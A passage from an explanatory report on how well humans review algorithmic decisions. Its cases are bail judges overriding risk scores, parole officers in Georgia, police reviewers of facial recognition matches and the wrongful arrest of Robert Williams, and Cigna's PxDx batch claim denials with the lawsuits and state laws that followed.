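None of these studies establishes whether the judges who departed from the tool were right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examine that question in a large mid-Atlantic city. They count a release as a failure if the defendant misses court or is arrested for a new crime, since those are the only risks bail judges there may legally consider.

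Their method compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, a judge might release 70% of defendants, 18% of whom then miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would release the 70% with the lowest scores. If only 15% of that group would have missed court or been arrested, the judge's overrides made the decisions worse, and if 20% would have, the overrides made them better. Fixing the release rate avoids penalizing lenient judges just for releasing more people.

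When a judge keeps defendants in jail, nobody can observe what they would have done if released. But this city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. Suppose that, among low-scoring defendants, the failure rate is 10% for judges who release 80% of them and 11% for judges who release 90%. Extending that trend suggests a rate of about 12% if judges released them all. Angelova and colleagues repeat this estimate for a range of scores and use it to fill in the algorithm's missing results.

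"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" finds that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by rejecting recommendations at random. The 10% of judges who did better than the algorithm beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

A court could not identify those better judges from their CVs or by counting their overrides. They resembled their colleagues in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

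Stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. Weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating factors that did predict trouble. They also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, and their results did not improve. In a survey, weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while stronger judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail.

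The main result depends on extending those lines beyond the data, but several ways of extending them gave similar answers, as did separate tests for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. The reasons for the difference are less certain because they come partly from what judges said about themselves. The study also covers only one city, so the 90% figure may not hold in Kentucky, where the tool was a much simpler checklist and judges mostly overrode it in one direction.

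### Parole officers in Georgia

Overrides look more useful in *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of people whom Georgia released on parole between 2013 and 2015. A score from 1 to 10 recommended standard, high or specialised supervision, and parole officers could choose a different level. In the main comparison, which covers 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cut-off, officers raised supervision for 1,254 and lowered it for 941.

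Raising supervision was associated with a drop of 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points in the share of people rearrested within three years, depending on the adjustments. Lowering it had no statistically significant effect. With all adjustments included, the estimated effect of lowering supervision was a drop of 1.1 points, with a margin of error from a drop of about 3 points to a rise of about 1. This is fairly reassuring about the officers' decisions to lower supervision, which also saved staff time.

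The result for raised supervision is less certain because officers chose whom to supervise more closely. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers picked people more likely to reoffend, so the true benefit may be even larger. Their figures are also consistent with a smaller benefit. The people whose supervision officers raised had more arrests for violence than those whose officers followed the score, but they were slightly older and had fewer arrests for felonies, drugs and property crime, so they might have reoffended less often anyway. The study relies on the random assignment of officers to parolees, but this doesn't make an officer's choice among those parolees random. Powell works for the Georgia agency that runs parole supervision.

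Even if the benefit is real, it doesn't show that officers predicted better than the algorithm. An override in Georgia gave someone more supervision, which could have reduced reoffending whoever received it. To measure the officers' judgement, researchers would have to give the same extra supervision to people chosen in another way and compare the results. Angelova and colleagues make roughly that comparison for release decisions, so their findings are better evidence on whether discretion improves predictions.

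### Error or judgement

Critics of this variation say it makes a defendant's freedom depend on which judge hears the case. A federal court accepted a version of that complaint about Harris County, Texas. According to *Judging Risk*, the court found that judges there had departed from recommendations to release defendants up to 66% of the time. An appeals court agreed that the county's bail system was unconstitutional because individual decisions were arbitrary in practice.

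The case for discretion is that judges know things a checklist omits. A defendant may have a place in a treatment program that starts tomorrow, or live in a county with no treatment. Two judges who respond sensibly to such facts will produce different release rates from the same scores. The best-performing tenth of judges in Angelova and colleagues' study show that this kind of knowledge can improve decisions, and a ban on overrides would stop judges from using it.

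But most judges in that city had similar opportunities to learn about defendants and used them badly. Cases were assigned at random, so different kinds of cases can't explain the judges' results either. Most overrides in that city are therefore better described as errors. Kentucky and Virginia are harder to assess because nobody has compared the outcomes of judges' decisions there with those the tool would have produced. Local conditions could explain some of the differences between counties in those states, but they can't easily explain why one Kentucky judge would treat Black and white defendants at the same risk level differently in the same month.

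Some variation comes from judges disagreeing about how much risk justifies jail, rather than from error or special knowledge. Two judges can agree that a defendant has a 10% chance of missing court and still disagree about whether to jail him. Kentucky's legislature tried to settle this question with its default, but the median judge overrode the default in almost two-thirds of the cases it covered. This resembles Lipsky's argument that officials with wide discretion end up making policy.

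Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges what the best judges pay attention to, and limiting the discretion of those who still do badly. A court would need several judges, many cases and something close to random assignment to tell which judges do well or badly, so a rural county with one judge could not make the comparison.

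## Police facial recognition: trained examiners and untrained officers

Whether two photographs show the same person is a question of fact, whereas two judges can disagree about bail without either making a factual mistake. Researchers can therefore measure how often people misjudge the output of facial recognition software, and can test trained and untrained reviewers on the same faces. Police forces use both kinds of reviewer, and some have arrested people with little evidence beyond a reviewer's opinion.

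### From a camera image to an arrest

An investigator starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, which is often a still from a security camera. Software compares the face with those in a database, such as mugshots or driving licence photos, and returns a list of the most similar ones. A person then compares each candidate with the probe image and decides whether any match. A match should count only as a lead to investigate. Before making an arrest, detectives are supposed to find evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as DNA or phone records.

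The software can return a list of similar faces even if the culprit isn't in the database, and in a large database some of those strangers will probably look convincing. Suppose a system wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. A search of 2,000 photographs would almost never produce a false match, but a search of 10 million would produce about ten. The reviewer would then see some of the closest lookalikes among 10 million people.

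Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) found in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that stricter thresholds leave reviewers with the hardest lookalikes. Their 801 untrained volunteers each judged 12 pairs of faces, nine of them false matches. They wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest threshold and 21% at the strictest. The paper's discussion says detection fell by more than half, but on these figures it fell from about 91% to 79%.

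Similar reviewers would probably do worse in police work, because the researchers used clear, front-facing photographs of only about 2,000 people, and a larger database would contain closer lookalikes. At the strictest setting, volunteers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some algorithms as from others, although all four were about equally accurate. Two police forces could therefore buy similarly accurate software, yet one force's reviewers could have a harder task than the other's.

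### Passport officers and facial examiners

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists like those police use. Participants saw a passport applicant's photograph and eight faces that software had picked from more than a million passport images. Half the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant's face or decide it wasn't there.

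| | Untrained people | Passport reviewers | Facial examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 48 | 24 | 7 |
| Face comparison in their work | None | One of many routine checks | Detailed analysis of suspected fraud |
| Lists judged correctly | 47.6% | 48.1% | 69.1% |

The passport reviewers used this kind of software every day, checking about 60 lists on average, yet they did no better than untrained people. The examiners did better mainly because they picked the wrong person less often, which is valuable in police work because a wrong pick can make an innocent person a suspect. They overlooked the right person about as often as everyone else did.

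These percentages are not error rates for police searches. Many of the photographs were taken years apart and some showed children, which made the task harder, but passport photographs are much clearer than most security footage. Examiners working on a criminal case can take far longer than 18 seconds.

People do better when they have only two faces to compare. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018), an article by the psychologist David White, describes a test on which students erred more than 30% of the time and professionals less than 10%. Individual accuracy in every group ranged from near chance to near perfect, so a force can't assume that a particular examiner is accurate just because examiners do well on average. Averaging several people's answers gave much more reliable results.

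### Training, experience and natural ability

Years in the job don't seem to make people better at comparing faces. In White, Kemp and colleagues' *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (2014), 30 Australian passport officers checked photographs against people standing in front of them. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, even though the researchers could choose lookalikes only from a small group of students. Officers with long experience were no more accurate than recent recruits. One likely reason is that officers rarely find out whether a decision was right, so they can repeat the same mistakes for years.

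Short courses don't seem to help either. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested people before and after four courses that police and other agencies use. Two one-hour online courses and a half-day course produced no improvement, though 93% of those who took the half-day course thought they had improved. A three-day course for British police produced small gains on some tests but not others. Organisations had been treating courses like these as proof that staff were competent to identify people.

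Facial examiners usually have much more preparation. *When experience does not promote expertise* links their skill to mentoring and slow, exhaustive comparison. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (2026) attributes it to rigorous training and professional experience rather than innate ability alone. But people who are naturally good at comparing faces may be more likely to become examiners and stay in the job. White and Dunn's study could not separate these explanations.

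Super-recognisers have an unusual natural talent for faces, often without specialist training. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven of them judged 76% of candidate lists correctly, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students, though the difference between super-recognisers and examiners could be due to chance. In *Selecting police super-recognisers*, they were far more accurate than examiners when both groups had only two seconds to look. A force that needs quick decisions might therefore do better to recruit by testing applicants than to train existing officers.

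### When reviewers see the algorithm's answer

Police reviewers usually know that software has picked out the face in front of them. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how such knowledge affects people. Their 343 volunteers judged pairs of faces, some with a label giving an earlier decision. Volunteers mistook two different people for the same person 25% of the time when the pair was labelled as the same person, 17% when it was labelled as different people and 19% when it had no label. The labels changed how much similarity volunteers needed before saying that two faces matched, but didn't make them noticeably worse at seeing differences between faces.

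The effect was almost the same whether volunteers thought the label came from a computer or a person. This is a problem for forces that rely on a second reviewer. If untrained reviewers each accept 21% of false matches, two working independently would both accept only about 4%. But a second reviewer who knows the first one's answer isn't independent, and a close lookalike may fool both reviewers even if they work separately.

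Other information about a candidate can mislead reviewers. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports an experiment in which 149 people compared images of real suspects with three lookalikes each. In one task, the researchers gave each lookalike a random confidence score. Participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar but were no more likely to identify that person as the criminal. In another task, the researchers randomly described one lookalike as having committed similar crimes, and participants picked that person most often.

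In the task with confidence scores, 110 participants picked one of the three faces, although all three presumably belonged to innocent people. Only 37 said that none matched. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and most failed an attention check, so the study is weak evidence about careful examiners. It is more relevant to police forces that let untrained officers read the results, particularly if the screen also shows a criminal record.

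Time pressure also makes people rely more on the software. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a simulated system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. They changed their minds on 17.7% of the two-second pairs and 14.8% of the ten-second pairs. Part of this difference was to be expected, because people with less time made more mistakes and so disagreed with an accurate system more often.

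Seeing the system's answer raised participants' average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. But they could have scored 92.3% by always agreeing with the system, so their review made the combined result worse. When the system was wrong, seeing its answer reduced their accuracy by 44% at two seconds and 31% at ten. The system made only two errors at each speed and the difference was not statistically significant, so it is still uncertain whether time pressure makes reviewers accept more of a system's mistakes (automation bias).

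A long shift may also make reviewers more inclined to say that faces match, as happened to people over the course of a session in *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016).

### Robert Williams's arrest

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and young daughters at their home in Farmington Hills, Michigan. They accused him of stealing watches from a Detroit shop in 2018 and held him for 30 hours. According to the Metro Times, a Detroit newspaper, the case against him began with two blurry surveillance photographs.

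The journalist Kashmir Hill described the search in *The New York Times* in June 2024. The software returned 243 photographs, and an old driving licence picture of Williams was ninth on the list. The state police examiner running the search judged him the best match and sent a report to a Detroit detective. The detective put Williams's picture in a lineup of six photographs and showed it to a security contractor who had supplied the shop's video, and the contractor picked Williams.

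The contractor had seen the thief only on video, so she was making another comparison with the same poor images. Her choice was also an unfair test of the examiner's. Williams was on the list because software had searched a huge database for faces like the thief's, so he was likely to look more like the thief than the other five men did, even if he was innocent.

The police had more than a year between the theft and the arrest to look for other evidence. Instead, the detective sought a warrant based on the lead and the lineup. Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective had left out facts the magistrate needed to assess the request, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case page from the ACLU, which represented him. The ACLU also says that Detroit had no facial recognition policy at the time of the search and had not trained its officers in the risks.

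Williams's case suggests that having an examiner is not enough. An examiner reviewed the list and chose the wrong man, and the later steps that should have exposed the mistake repeated it.

### Detroit's new rules

Detroit agreed in 2024 to change its procedures and to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The agreement, attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), addresses almost every step that went wrong.

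| Step | Williams's case | 2024 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Shoplifting | Only violent crimes and first-degree home invasion |
| Choosing a lead | A state police examiner picked Williams | Two examiners and a supervisor must sign |
| Lineup witness | A contractor who had watched the video | Somebody who saw the suspect in person |
| Showing the photographs | Six in one lineup | One at a time, by an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect |
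| Evidence for an arrest | The lead and the lineup | Further independent evidence and written approval from two commanders |

Police also need independent evidence against a person before they hold a lineup. This is probably the most useful change, because it stops a lookalike from becoming a suspect and then being "confirmed" by a witness who notices the same resemblance. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* says that lineups based solely on facial recognition leads led to every wrongful arrest involving the technology in Detroit. Showing photographs one at a time also helps, because a witness who sees them all together may choose the closest resemblance even if nobody matches (ACLU, 2024).

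Examiners must also report anything that makes the probe image less reliable, any edits made to it, and how many other photographs of the candidate the database holds. If the database holds several newer photographs of the candidate but the software ranks only an old one highly, a detective has reason to doubt the match.

The agreement has weaknesses at the comparison stage. It doesn't require the second examiner to judge the faces without knowing the first examiner's choice, or require examiners to pass an accuracy test. It also requires detectives to learn how the software works, why a lead isn't an identification, and that studies have found the technology less accurate for people with darker skin. This training may help detectives use leads better, even if it doesn't improve anyone's ability to compare faces.

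Under its agreement with Williams, Detroit had 180 days to audit arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition leads between 2017 and August 2023, and a year to train the detectives who use the technology. Where the audit found no independent evidence, the police had to tell the prosecutor. But the agreement doesn't require the city to publish the audit, so the public may not learn how many cases resembled Williams's. Until June 2028, Williams's lawyers can ask the court to enforce the agreement if they learn that police have broken it.

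### Forces with fewer checks

Specialist review was uncommon when US police first adopted facial recognition widely. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), a survey of US police forces by Clare Garvie, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle at Georgetown University, found only eight systems in which specialised staff reviewed and narrowed down the possible matches. Other forces largely left this to ordinary officers. Doing so avoids the cost of specialists and can give officers a quick answer, but the results for untrained people suggest that it also produces many more mistaken leads.

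Federal agencies often had no training requirement either. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies in *Facial Recognition Services* (2023). All seven began using commercial or non-profit search services without requiring training, and staff ran about 60,000 searches before any requirement applied. At the FBI, only 10 of 196 people with access to one service had completed the training the bureau recommended. The audit didn't measure how many of these searches produced a wrong lead. Towler and colleagues' results suggest that a short course might not have reduced the number of wrong leads, although it could have taught staff not to treat a lead as an identification.

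Written rules don't always change what detectives do. In January 2025, *The Washington Post* reported in "Arrested by AI" that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after facial recognition matches without independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy. The newspaper could examine detailed records from only 23 departments, so the finding doesn't give a national rate, but it shows that failures like those in Williams's case also happened outside Detroit.

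New York's police have a specialist unit that runs searches and tells detectives that a match is not enough for an arrest. Detectives still arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert Williams, in April 2025 on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman, *The New York Times* reported that August. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. Like the contractor in Detroit, the woman picked the wrong man from a photo lineup after a facial recognition search, even though she had seen the offender in person and the contractor had not. Detroit's current rules would have required independent evidence before that lineup. Comparing the two men's heights would have given a detective a good reason not to hold it.

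### London's live trials

London's Metropolitan Police tested a different use of the technology between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scanned people in the street and alerted officers when a face resembled one on a watchlist. Officers then had moments to compare the images before the person walked away.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of these trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Of the 42 alerts they could assess, officers rejected 16 and tried to stop the person in the other 26. Four of them disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22 and found that the system had identified 8 correctly and 14 incorrectly.

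Review spared some people a needless stop, but nearly two-thirds of the stops still involved the wrong person. The numbers are small, and a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken arrest, because an officer can check somebody's identity on the spot. Fussey and Murray thought officers tended to presume they should act on an alert. Labels had a similar effect on Howard and colleagues' volunteers, even though they did not have to chase anyone through a crowd.

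London's system now produces far fewer false alerts. The force counted ten among roughly 2,000 alerts in its annual report for the year to September 2025. This makes a stop much more likely to be justified, but it may make the remaining errors harder for officers to catch. White and Dunn cite laboratory evidence that people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare, and an officer in London could now work for months without seeing a false alert.

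### The police case and the missing numbers

Police argue that the technology gives them leads in serious cases that they might otherwise never solve. New York's police said that in 2019 their specialist unit received 9,850 requests and found 2,510 possible matches, including some in 68 murder and 66 rape investigations. Those figures don't show how many of the matches were right or how many of the cases detectives would have solved anyway.

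Police can also point out that people misidentify suspects without software. After a series of US bank robberies in 2014, Steve Talley's estranged ex-wife wrongly said he was the robber in security footage, and an FBI facial examiner later supported her. Talley was badly injured during his arrest and spent almost two months in maximum-security detention. In the test that White described in his UNSW article, combining one examiner's answers with those of the best algorithm gave a perfect score, which neither achieved alone. This is a good argument for combining independent judgments, but not for letting an untrained officer look at the software's answer and approve it.

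Lists of solved murders and wrongful arrests can't show how often searches go wrong. Three known wrongful arrests in 300 searches would be a much higher rate than three in 30,000. The rate also depends on which total is used. London's ten false alerts were about 0.0003% of the more than three million faces scanned that year, or about 0.5% of alerts. The first figure is relevant to someone walking past a camera, and the second to an officer deciding whether to trust an alert.

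Forces also need to know how often the culprit is in the database. In an invented example, two forces each run 1,000 searches and have equally good examiners. When the culprit is on the list, the examiners pick the right person 80% of the time and the wrong one 5% of the time. When the culprit isn't on it, they pick somebody in 10% of those searches.

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with the culprit in the database | 500 | 100 |
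| Correct leads | 400 | 80 |
| Wrong leads | 75 | 95 |
| Share of leads that are wrong | 16% | 54% |

Force B's leads are wrong more than three times as often as Force A's, although the two forces' examiners are equally skilled. Force B may be investigating more first-time offenders or searching a smaller collection of mugshots. A detective who moved from Force A to Force B and trusted leads as much as before would pursue many more innocent people.

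Each week, Detroit's police must tell their civilian oversight board how many searches they ran, what crimes were involved, how many leads the searches produced and how many searches produced none. The board can use these figures to calculate how often a search yields a name. To estimate how often the name is wrong, it would also need to know how many leads detectives later ruled out, and even that count would leave out mistakes that nobody discovered.

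## Cigna's batch denials: medical review measured in seconds

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused through a system called PxDx. By comparison, the passport reviewers who took the face-matching test had 18 seconds for each list. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum had examined internal Cigna documents, which showed more than 300,000 PxDx denials over two months in 2022. Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate.

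These reviewers had medical training and the formal power to approve a claim, which many of the police officers and nurses in the earlier cases lacked. But by ProPublica's account they had almost no time and never opened a patient's file.

### How PxDx works

PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". For each procedure in the system, Cigna lists the diagnoses it accepts as reasons for doing it. When a doctor bills for a test, software compares the diagnosis code on the bill with that list. If the code is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denials in batches. The patient then gets a letter saying the test was not medically necessary.

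All this happens after the treatment, and a PxDx denial determines who pays for it. In prior authorization, by contrast, a doctor asks for the insurer's approval beforehand.

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician brought in by Cigna in 2010 to find savings, led the team that built PxDx. Normally, a nurse screened a claim before a medical director reviewed it, and a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. For cheap tests, it cost Cigna less to pay the bill than to deny the claim. PxDx made it worthwhile to refuse such claims because nobody had to read the file.

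Cigna's estimates for one nerve test show that the savings depended on quick reviews. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for the test without review. Staff calculated that adding the test to PxDx would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary review, at a few hundred dollars, would have cost more than that. The reviews were therefore hasty by design, not because a growing queue had gradually sped them up.

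### A hundred hours of doctors' time

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. The table compares this with slower reviews, assuming one doctor works about 350 hours in two months.

| Average time per denial | Total time | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 14 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 71 |

Three medical directors issued most of the denials. One denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average review speed, and the other two denied more than 80,000 and 63,000.

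Some reviews may have been longer than the average, but not many. Spending five minutes on each of just 1,200 cases, or 0.4% of the total, would have used up all 100 hours. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", faster than the recorded average of a minute for 50.

### What a doctor could check

Cigna's lawyers described the review in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit summarised their cases. They said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. They disputed the 1.2-second figure but gave none of their own.

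A doctor who knew the policy by heart could perhaps check 50 diagnosis codes in a minute, but that would only repeat the comparison the software had already made, and software is better at it. The doctor could not find out whether somebody had entered the wrong code, what symptoms the patient had or what earlier tests had found. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked even basic information such as race and gender.

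Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". A reviewer who read his record would have found both the reason for the test and the result.

Doctors elsewhere in Cigna caught mistakes by reading files. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how Debby Day, then a medical director, noticed that a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Correcting the name avoided an almost certain denial. Day said her managers cared more about speed than accuracy and warned her in 2020 that she might lose her job if she didn't work faster. This is one former employee's account of a different kind of review, but it suggests the pressure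 for speed at Cigna wasn't limited to PxDx.

Muney defends the system by saying it simply found claims Cigna had a right to refuse. If the list of diagnoses is complete and the codes are right, having a doctor open the file adds expense and changes nothing. That is a reasonable argument for automatic denials but a poor one for putting a doctor's signature on them, because the signature implies to patients that somebody with medical training has considered their case.

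### Why few appeals prove little

Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. For insurance denials in general, Rogin reported on *PBS News Hour* that customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million in 2021.

No public figures show how PxDx appeals ended overall. Cigna says its medical directors would reverse a denial if they received information showing that the test was necessary. But van Terheyden's first appeal failed because a second Cigna doctor objected that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. He then took the case to an independent reviewer. Seven months after the blood test, the reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

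A low appeal rate would be reassuring only if nearly everyone with a wrongly denied claim appealed. Many people will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than appeal, and former Cigna employees said the company knew this. Others may have no reason to appeal because the clinic absorbs the loss and never bills them.

In a hypothetical example, two insurers each deny 1,000 claims. The first wrongly denies 40, and all 40 of those patients appeal. The second wrongly denies 400, but only 40 of those patients appeal. If ten patients whose claims were correctly denied also appeal at each company, both have an appeal rate of 5%, although the second made ten times as many mistakes.

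Success rates on appeal can mislead too. A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth alleges that an algorithm called nH Predict has a 90% error rate, but the figure is based on denials that patients appealed, and those patients may have had unusually strong cases. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the suit has survived a major legal challenge and that UnitedHealth has had to hand over internal information.

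Cigna could measure its error rate by having doctors read the full records for a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone had appealed. A sample of 400 would estimate the rate to within about five percentage points and would take 33 hours to review at five minutes per denial.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) defended PxDx in a press release on July 27, 2023, three days after patients sued. Cigna also published a longer statement, which makes these points:

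- PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D screening. It doesn't cover most ultrasounds.
- The software automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks, which speeds up payment to doctors. PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.
- More than 200 diagnoses justify a vitamin D test. For other patients, research suggests that the test doesn't improve treatment.
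- Nobody loses care, because the review comes after treatment. Clinics in Cigna's network shouldn't bill patients for a denied test, so most patients pay nothing extra.
- A doctor can resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code, discuss it with a medical director or appeal.
- The software has matched codes for over a decade and involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence.
- Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, uses a similar process, as do other insurers.
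- The savings go to Cigna's clients, such as employers, and medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

The 94% is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If 300,000 denials were the other 6%, PxDx handled about 5 million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them automatically. This supports Cigna's point that the system mostly approves claims. But the 94% describes the software's decisions, and Cigna doesn't report how often its doctors looked at a mismatch and decided to pay anyway, which would be a much better measure of the review.

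The comparison with other insurers also has some support. Muney said that his team had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, and insurance executives told ProPublica that similar systems had existed across the industry. The comparison with Medicare is disputed. Cigna says that Medicare rejects a claim if its coverage guidelines don't accept the diagnosis, and doesn't let the doctor discuss the claim with a medical reviewer. ProPublica says that Medicare's automatic system stops wrongly coded claims but doesn't refuse payment on medical grounds. Even if Cigna is right about Medicare, that wouldn't show whether Cigna kept its own promise that a medical director would decide.

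Cigna's claim about savings is true of plans in which an employer pays the medical bills and hires Cigna to run the plan. When Cigna pays the bills itself, it saves money by refusing a claim, at least until it adjusts its premiums. PxDx matches codes against a list, which makes it an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether services were medically necessary.

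### What the court has decided

The main ruling so far is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. Six patients had sued on behalf of everyone in a similar position. Their plans said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used PxDx and issued the denials.

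Judge Dale Drozd disagreed, holding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He therefore let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. He also let them pursue a claim under a California law that allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

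The ruling doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors worked as the patients allege. At this stage a judge assumes that the patients' factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The ruling also sets no minimum time for a review.

Cigna also won several points. Its evidence showed that PxDx had never reviewed the claims of three of the six patients, including one refused payment for an ultrasound. The judge dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The remaining claims are mainly about how Cigna reviews cases. To win an order changing that process, the patients would not have to prove that any particular test was necessary.

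Another patient left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Two remain. The judge had already dismissed one patient's California claim as filed too late, so the state-law part of the case now depends on the other. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, shows that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed that the patients ask to represent a wider class by October 29, 2026, with Cigna's response due in January 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

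### The state laws that followed

Some regulators thought existing law might already forbid what ProPublica described. Maryland's insurance regulator said that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to meet the state's requirement to be objective and flexible. Several states have since passed laws that deal directly with software.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, sets the most detailed requirements for the reviewer. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or health professional competent in the specific clinical issues may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history "as applicable" and the patient's individual circumstances. The law covers reviews both before and after treatment. It applies to any "artificial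 intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by saying that its system only matches codes.

A doctor who signs 50 denials without opening a file seems to break this rule. An insurer might answer that the clinical history isn't applicable to a simple test, and that the diagnosis code describes the patient's circumstances. A court would have to decide when that argument is valid.

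Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The individual review requirement is probably the clearest obstacle to signing denials in batches. The ban on relying "solely" on a recommendation is weaker, because a doctor who glanced at a code could claim to have done more than accept the software's answer.

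Maryland's HB 820, in force since October 2025, resembles California's law. Software must account for the individual patient's history and circumstances, and may not replace the health professional's role or deny care itself. Insurers must review the software's performance at least quarterly. Maryland's general rules on denials also require a physician from the same specialty as the treatment, a stricter standard than California's.

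Nebraska's LB 77, in force since January 2026, requires less. It prohibits using an algorithm based on artificial intelligence as the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer that used a simple list of codes could argue that the rule didn't apply because its system wasn't artificial intelligence.

ERISA generally prevents states from applying their insurance laws to health plans that employers fund themselves. People in those plans may have to rely on the plan's wording, so the ruling on what "by a medical director" means could help patients whom the new statutes don't protect.

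None of these four laws sets a minimum time for a review or requires an insurer to record how long it took. A doctor could evade a fixed minimum by leaving a file open for five minutes without reading it, and some coding errors take only seconds to confirm. Requiring insurers to keep records would be more useful and probably cheap. Cigna already sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of their PxDx cases, and Rucker and Armstrong report that it tracked the minutes its doctors spent on decisions. If insurers also had to record which documents a doctor opened and how often the doctor rejected the software's result, a regulator could check for batch signing without relying on a leaked spreadsheet.

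## Medicare's six contractors: one rule on human review, six ways of working

In January 2026 the US government began a pilot that required human review from the start and gave the work to six private companies, one per state. Under the pilot, doctors treating people in traditional Medicare need prior authorization for certain procedures, and a licensed clinician must review a request before a company refuses it. Cigna's PxDx denials, by contrast, came after treatment, and patients had to go to court over what their plans had promised about a doctor's review. All six companies have the same instructions and payment formula, so large differences between the states must come from something else, such as the companies' software, their staff or the requests that local doctors send.

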